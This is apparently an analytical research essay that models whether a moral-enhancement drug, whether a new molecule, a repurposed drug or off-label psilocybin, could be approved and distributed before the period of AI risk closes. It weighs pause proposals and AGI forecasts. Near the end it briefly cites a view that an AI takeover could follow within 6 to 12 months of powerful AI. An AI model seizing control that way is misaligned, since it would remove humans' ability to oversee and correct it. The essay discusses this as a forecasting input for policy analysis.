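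| Programme | C | R | Total if the rest goes twice as fast | Total if the rest goes ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug, follow-up of up to a year | 2 | 12 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| New drug, two-year follow-up | 4.5 | 12 | 10.5 | 5.7 |
| Existing drug, follow-up of up to a year | 1.5 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Existing drug, two-year follow-up | 4 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

All figures are in years and apply only if the first compound works. For new drugs, they exclude the time needed to find a target. The general speed-up includes faster review, which would depend on officials as much as on software.

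At ten times the pace, a new drug with short follow-up takes 3.2 years. This is slightly longer than the records set by osimertinib and elexacaftor, but the 3.2 years also include discovery and animal work. The length of follow-up matters far more at this pace, because two-year follow-up adds about 18% to a 14-year programme but 78% to a 3.2-year one. The international guideline's requirement that 100 people take a drug for a year adds almost no time to a slow trial, but would become one of the main limits on a fast one.

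Amodei expected this objection. He accepted that experiments on living things can be sped up only so much, but argued that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many people to detect a benefit. He reasoned that a drug with a large effect would get through trials sooner. He is right about the number of people, as the record times suggest. But however large the effect, researchers can only show that a change in character lasts by checking again later.

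Researchers could reduce the delay from failures by testing several drugs at once. If ten existing drugs each had a 14% chance of approval, and their chances were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.86^10 ≈ 78%.

The true figure would be lower, because 14% is probably too high for a moral enhancer and many of the drugs would depend on the same ideas about serotonin or dopamine. Running the trials in parallel would mostly take money. AI would contribute by choosing ten drugs worth testing and organising the work.

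Other experts expect much slower progress in medicine than Amodei does. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a survey from June and July 2026. The median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI advances rapidly by 2030, and 85 if it advances slowly. Amodei's essay suggested that human lifespan might double to about 150 within his five to ten years. Many of the experts also doubted that AI-discovered treatments would soon do much to reduce deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, because poverty and weak health systems stop people from getting existing treatments. This suggests that a moral enhancer for the whole world would meet long delays after approval, though a few hundred people at AI companies would not have trouble getting one. The survey is not direct evidence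 about the speed of trials.

### AI that arrives too late

Relying on AI to speed up the drug could mean getting it too late. Amodei's five to ten years start only once "powerful AI" exists, meaning systems more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Such AI could also do AI research, so the main period of risk would already have begun. If AI then took three years to produce a moral enhancer, the drug would help only if the period continued for longer than that.

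Medicine is also likely to speed up less than AI research. AI researchers have to wait for computers to finish their experiments, but they don't have to observe a volunteer for a year, so their equivalent of C is much smaller. There is already some sign of this difference, as Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks has roughly doubled in pace while drug trials have become slower. A general improvement in AI that speeds up both fields may therefore bring the deadline forward by more than it brings the drug forward.

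The best reply is that drug developers don't need AI this powerful. The rentosertib project began 30 months before the drug's first trials, which puts its start in 2019, when no AI system posed a threat of catastrophe. Software that designs molecules or predicts the shapes of proteins doesn't need to be able to write code or run a company. Language models that could find volunteers and draft applications already exist.

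Governments could also slow AI research without slowing biomedical uses of AI. Amodei's proposed waiting period would restrict a new model from helping to build its successor, but it need not stop the same model from planning drug trials. A longer slowdown on those terms would postpone the danger while work on the drug continued. The two uses might be hard to separate, since a general model that is good at biological research is probably also good at AI research. Specialised biology software would be easier to separate, but some of it could help people design dangerous viruses, one of Persson and Savulescu's original worries.

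Today's AI could speed up drug development by much less than tenfold. For a new molecule, discovery at Insilico's pace would cut the time from 14 years to between 10.5 and 12.5, and halving the enrolment time and gaps as well would cut it to about 8.5 to 10.5. For a repurposed drug, the time would fall from nearly seven years to a little under five.

Current AI might help most by using existing records to compare how patients behave on and off common medicines. In some countries, researchers can link prescriptions to court and employment records. Such a study would be less conclusive than a trial, but it could take months rather than years and could show which of these drugs should be tested in trials first.

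## Putting the two timelines together

A simple model can estimate when a moral enhancer could reach the right people, and how likely that is to happen before the risk window closes. Some of its inputs are guesses, but the choice of AI forecast affects the answer more than most of those guesses do.

### The model

The date on which a drug could start to help is

ready date = start date + discovery and preclinical years + clinical development time + years to reach the intended users.

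Clinical development time already includes the regulator's review. The chance that a programme produces a drug in time is

chance of being in time = chance that the programme succeeds × chance that the window is still open on the ready date.

Multiplying the two chances is correct only if they are independent, which they probably aren't. Suppose AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly. If it advances quickly, it raises a drug's chance of success from 6% to 12%, but the window has only a 10% chance of still being open. If it advances slowly, the drug's chance stays at 6% and the window has a 90% chance of being open. On average the drug has a 9% chance of success and the window has a 50% chance of being open, and multiplying these gives 4.5%. The correct answer is 3.3%, because the drug is more likely to succeed in the case where the window has probably closed. Multiplying the averages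 would instead give too low an answer if a frightened government both slowed AI down and paid for drug trials. The calculations below ignore both effects.

### Three routes from January 2027

For a new molecule, discovery and animal work take about five years, and Brown and colleagues estimate 9.1 years for a typical drug's clinical development. A programme that starts in January 2027 would therefore be approved after 14.1 years, in February 2041. The shorter estimates for each stage add up to approval in early 2039, and the longer ones to the start of 2043. These dates do not include the time needed to find a biological target.

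A repurposed drug needs no discovery and can skip about 18 months of phase 1, so it would take 7.6 years and be approved in August 2034. If the 18 months are instead subtracted from Brown and colleagues' unadjusted median of 8.3 years, approval would come in late 2033.

The third route is off-label use of a drug that the FDA approves in 2027. Psilocybin is the obvious example, since clinics could probably start using it between October 2027 and February 2028. However, its safety rules might prevent them from treating healthy people.

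Even if a compound had already passed its animal tests, entered human trials on January 1, 2027 and matched osimertinib's record of 984 days from first human trial to approval, the FDA would not approve it until September 11, 2029. No such compound exists for moral behaviour, and osimertinib received accelerated approval, which an enhancer for healthy people could not get.

The table shows how many years each route has to spare if the window closes at the end of the year given. A minus sign means the drug would be approved after the window closes.

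| Route | Ready, before distribution | 2027 | 2028 | 2039 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New molecule | February 2041 | −13.1 | −12.1 | −1.1 | 9.9 |
| Repurposed drug | August 2034 | −6.6 | −5.6 | 5.4 | 16.4 |
| New compound at record speed | September 2029 | −1.7 | −0.7 | 10.3 | 21.3 |
| Psilocybin off-label | February 2028 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 22.9 |

The first two closing dates represent the AI Futures Project's forecast. The other two are the years by which the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives AGI a 25% and a 50% chance of arriving, assuming it arrives this century. In all four columns, the window is assumed to close as soon as the AI arrives.

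If the main period of AI risk ends by the end of 2028, every route that needs new trials is too slow, including the record-speed one. If the period lasts until 2050, all the routes are fast enough, and the timing objection fails. If it ends in 2039, a typical new molecule would be approved too late, but a repurposed drug would be approved more than five years before the period ends.

Those five years could easily disappear in distribution, since persuading most of the adult population to take a pill might well take that long.

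### How many programmes it would take

Most programmes fail, so a government that wanted a moral enhancer by a certain date would have to pay for several at once. If each has a chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 1 − P, where P is the desired chance of at least one success, gives

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p).

The likelihood of approval for psychiatric drugs has been between 6% and 9%. At 6%, 12 compounds would have to enter human trials for a 50% chance of at least one approval, and 38 for a 90% chance.

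A programme that starts with just a target has a lower chance, about 2.1% (35% × 6%), because only about 35% of such projects reach human trials. A repurposed drug might have a 14% chance at best.

| Type of programme | Chance of success | Number for a 50% chance | Number for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New molecule, starting from a target | 2.1% | 33 | 109 |
| New compound entering phase 1 | 6% | 12 | 38 |
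| Repurposed drug entering phase 2 | 14% | 5 | 16 |

More drugs would be needed if they had the same mechanism. Suppose all 38 compounds act on one serotonin receptor, and there is a 20% chance that this receptor affects moral behaviour. If it does, each compound has a 30% chance of approval, so each one's overall chance is still 6%. But the chance that at least one succeeds can't exceed 20%, however many compounds the government pays for. Sixteen repurposed drugs with different mechanisms would be a better investment if researchers could find that many with any sign of a moral effect, but laboratory studies have so far produced about half a dozen.

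### When delay matters more than failure

The panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2039 and 40% by the end of 2050, after allowing for the chance that it never arrives this century. Drawing straight lines between these points, and from today to the first of them, gives an 88% chance that the window will still be open in August 2034 and a 78% chance in February 2041. For a single programme, the chances of being in time are then

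0.021 × 0.78 ≈ 1.6% for a new molecule

0.14 × 0.88 ≈ 12% for a repurposed drug.

On this forecast, failure is the main obstacle. If the new molecule were ready tomorrow, its chance of arriving in time would rise only from 1.6% to 2.1%, but if it were certain to succeed, that chance would be 78%. Running 16 independent repurposing programmes would give a 79% chance of having at least one drug in time (0.90 × 0.88).

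The reverse is true for someone who mostly believes the AI Futures Project. Lifland and colleagues don't estimate how likely the window is to be open in the 2030s, but such a person might put it at 10% in August 2034 and 5% in February 2041. The chance of at least one approval in time would then be only 9% with sixteen repurposed drugs, and less than 5% with 109 new molecules. More money can't raise either figure above 10% unless it speeds up the trials.

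The off-label route has almost no delay, so its success depends nearly entirely on whether the drug works. The AI Futures Project's figures for top-expert-dominating AI imply a 35 to 65% chance that the window will still be open when psilocybin reaches clinics. If psilocybin has a 10% chance of improving the decisions that matter, its overall chance of helping in time is between 3.5% and 6.5%. That 10% is a guess, and the evidence from healthy volunteers doesn't support anything much higher.

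### How long a pause would have to last

Each negative number in the table of routes is the length of the pause that route would need. If the window would otherwise close at the end of 2028, a repurposed drug would need a pause of 5.6 years and a new molecule 12.1 years, plus the time for distribution. Psilocybin would need no pause, but a trial of its moral effects that began in January 2028 would not finish until about May 2030, so leaders who wanted to see the results before taking it would need a pause of about 17 months.

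Dario Amodei's proposed waiting periods would add up to at most 15 months over five generations of models. That would be long enough only for the imaginary compound, and only if it were developed at record speed.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends "Plan A", a much longer delay in which the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A repurposed drug would be ready years before the end of 2040, and a typical new molecule shortly after it. But AI would still advance under the plan. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans would still be in paid work by the mid-2030s. AI that capable should also speed up drug development. If it halved the time needed for everything except the period when volunteers take the drug, a new molecule would take about eight years and be ready in 2035.

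The discussion of *AI 2040* includes longer pauses, such as "Plan S", which aims for more than 25 years. One commenter proposed destroying the factories and machines that make advanced chips, so that even if the agreement collapsed, it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild them and train leading models again. That would probably be enough time to get a new molecule approved, whether or not governments stayed friendly. A member of the project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain a larger advantage if nobody else had many.

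*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty with no fixed end date that would last until developers can build superintelligence safely. By the paper's own account, the United States would give up its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would bear costs.

Relying on a long pause weakens the case for the drug. To hold a pause for 12 years, governments and companies would have to resist temptation, keep promises to rivals and put future people ahead of present profits. Those are the kinds of behaviour that a moral enhancer should produce. Leaders who can already behave this way need the drug less, and a new molecule will arrive too late to help those who can't. The drug could still help by making a pause last longer or by improving decisions about when to end it. A repurposed drug is easier to defend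 because it would require only five or six years of restraint.

If there is only one long-term solution, bringing it forward by a year is worth as much as extending the pause by a year. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes this point about a different kind of enhancement in *FAQ: Isn’t AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026). Halving the time that drug trials lose to enrolment and to gaps between phases would save about two years, and it would be much easier to negotiate than two more years of an international ban.

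### If only a few hundred people need the drug

One reply to the timing objection is that a few hundred company heads, researchers and officials will make most of the important decisions about AI, so the drug doesn't need mass distribution or approval for the general public. In the model, this reduces the time needed to reach the intended users to almost zero. Prescribing an existing drug off-label would also remove the clinical development time, but neither change affects the chance that the drug works.

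Gregory Conan, then a student at George Fox University in Oregon, published a similar argument in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. In *Who needs 'moral bioenhancement' most?*, Cook quotes his suggestion that "perhaps the best possible use" of moral enhancement would be on political leaders, because power corrupts people and so many evils come from leaders' orders. Conan would make it compulsory for police officers and politicians. He proposes using lithium, omega-3 supplements and a mild form of brain stimulation. These already exist, so his proposal would avoid most of the delay if they worked.

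He justifies compulsion by saying public servants already accept higher moral standards than other people. The head of an AI company has not accepted any such standard, though a board could in principle make treatment a condition of the job.

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) give another reason to concentrate on a few people. They argue that highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic dictators had a part in some of history's greatest catastrophes, and that such a person with access to transformative AI could threaten humanity's survival. They favour better ways to measure malevolence. A reliable test would let companies and governments keep such people out of power without waiting for a drug, although developing one would involve some of the same measurement problems as developing the drug.

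Persson and Savulescu thought in 2008 that the people who most needed moral enhancement would be the least likely to want it, and concluded that a safe and effective enhancer should be compulsory. How much a voluntary drug would reduce the risk depends on who takes it. Suppose that 300 people each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe through recklessness, which makes the total risk about 26%. If 240 of them take a drug that halves their own chance, the total falls to about 17%. Now suppose instead that ten of the 300 are responsible for all the danger, with a 3% chance each. The total is again about 26%, but it doesn't fall if only the other 290 take the drug.

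Gibson (2020), in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, notes that Persson and Savulescu's later work has moved away from compulsion, and offers an alternative. If bad behaviour spreads from person to person like an infection, a voluntary programme could protect everyone once enough people had joined, as vaccination does through herd immunity. In the simplest version of herd immunity theory, each case infects R others when nobody is protected, and a perfect vaccine stops the spread once a share 1 − 1/R of the population is vaccinated. If each badly behaved person corrupted two others, half the population would have to take a perfect enhancer. If the drug prevented only half the spread, everyone would have to take it.

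Gibson's argument could hold within a single company, where people do copy their colleagues' standards. That copying would not protect anyone from a person who acts alone, the case that worried Persson and Savulescu most. To influence the public as a whole, the drug would still need so many users that distributing it would take years.

A drug could also improve individuals and make the group worse. Fabiano (2018), in *Probing the risks of moral enhancement*, warns that a drug that makes people more willing to cooperate can have unexpected effects on groups. A more cooperative research team might share safety findings more freely, or its members might become more reluctant to report each other. Nobody has tested any of the candidate drugs on a team making a difficult decision together.

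Checking whether people are honest might do more for an agreement between governments than trying to make them honest. A comment on *We have to Upgrade* suggests that brain-connected devices could one day let American and Chinese leaders prove they were telling the truth about an AI treaty. But reliable devices of that kind are probably further away than a repurposed drug.

### If people start sooner

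Another reply is that a long lead time is a reason to start now. In the model, starting earlier makes the drug ready earlier by the same number of years. This can't help if the window closes in 2028, since even a start in January 2027 is too late for any route that needs trials. An earlier start helps most if the window is likely to close around the time the drug would be ready.

The best published version of this argument comes from the debate about raising human intelligence. Some people who worry about AI want to produce much cleverer humans who could work out how to make AI safe. Benson-Tilsen favours doing this by choosing or editing the genes of future children. He concedes that if AGI arrives within 15 years, his method will be almost useless, because the children will still be growing up. But he doesn't think anyone should be very confident of such a short timeline.

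He supports this with hazard rates. If AGI has a chance h of arriving in each year, the chance that it has not arrived after t years is (1 − h)^t. At 10% a year, the median arrival time is under seven years. Bringing a solution forward from year 50 to year 40 is still worth

0.9^40 − 0.9^50 ≈ 1 percentage point

of extinction risk, on his assumption that AGI without a solution means extinction. At 5% a year it is worth about five points.

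The same calculation is more favourable for a drug, because the years in question are nearer. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, a new molecule that is certain to succeed has a 23% chance of being ready before AGI if work starts in January 2027 and an 8% chance if it starts ten years later, so starting now gains about 15 percentage points. A single programme with a 2.1% chance of success gains about 0.3 points, and 109 such programmes, if independent, together gain about 13.

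Benson-Tilsen also assumes that a solution removes all the danger once it arrives. A moral enhancer would at best remove some of it. If it removed a tenth of the danger, the gain from all 109 programmes would be about 1.3 points. That would still be very valuable if extinction is at stake, but the same money might achieve more if spent on AI safety research or on negotiating a pause.

He replies that enhancement is badly neglected, and asks whether you would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to speed up human intelligence enhancement. Hardly anyone is trying to develop a moral enhancer either, so the first few million dollars might achieve a lot. But his case for genetic enhancement depends on a clear technical path, which moral enhancement doesn't have yet. Researchers working on genetic enhancement can learn from the genes and abilities of people already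 alive.

Benson-Tilsen is also pessimistic about methods for adults. Each experiment takes months or years, and a year's wait yields only one data point per volunteer, so he expects the work to take decades. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, someone who co-wrote an influential post on editing adult brain cells now calls it "very overly optimistic". These people are discussing much larger changes than a pill could produce, and existing drugs are easier to test than brain surgery. But they have thought hard about how to enhance adults before a deadline, and none of them expects it to be quick.

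The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which also favours making humans smarter, says in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that enhancement is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032 and can't run alongside AI development. It calls for shutting down the AI companies first, which would give the enhanced researchers years or decades to work.

Enhancing people's abilities could even bring the danger closer. Kokotajlo doubts that greater intelligence would make people more cautious about AI, since many of those racing to build it are already very intelligent. He also thinks that raising the whole population's intelligence would take at least 30 or 40 years. Moral enhancement avoids the first problem if it works as intended, and a pill avoids most of the wait for a new generation. In principle, such a pill therefore suits a short deadline better, though virtue is much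 harder to measure than intelligence.

Gordon and Ragonese propose giving cognitive enhancers to the scientists looking for moral enhancers. This might help them find a target sooner, but it would not change the start date or shorten the follow-up.

The case for starting now is therefore strongest for cheap work on existing drugs. Studies of patients' records would take months, a trial of daily citalopram would take about two and a half years, and the results would also be useful if the longer forecasts are right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that people should prepare for superintelligence in 2027 but also have a fallback in case it takes longer. A small research programme would be a reasonable part of that fallback.

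### If the danger continues after AI arrives

The table of routes assumes that the window closes when transformative AI arrives, but human decisions could still matter for years afterwards. If so, the window is more likely to be open on the ready date, and the rest of the model stays the same. Mowshowitz separates the date when AI reaches some level of ability from the "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The model needs the second date, but hardly any forecasters give it.

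If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2028, the window would have to stay open for another 5.6 years for a repurposed drug to be useful at today's pace, or 12.1 years for a new molecule. The AI might shorten those periods. Suppose that from 2029 it speeds up everything tenfold except the time volunteers spend taking the drug. A new-molecule programme that began in January 2027 would then need one year for work that takes about ten years today, plus two years for treatment and follow-up, so it would finish at the end of 2031. A repurposed drug would be ready in late 2030.

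So a window of two or three years after AI arrived could be enough, if someone had already started the programme and the regulator kept up. Nobody knows whether the window would last that long. Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months. If that happened, both drugs would be too late. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks it is unlikely but realistic that humanity will pass the point of no return that year.

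Who would need to take the drug also depends on why the period of AI risk hasn't ended. If companies have slowed down voluntarily, the few hundred people whose behaviour matters could get the drug almost immediately. If the remaining danger is that people will misuse obedient AI, a drug that arrived in 2031 would have to reach billions of people, including those who least want to take it.
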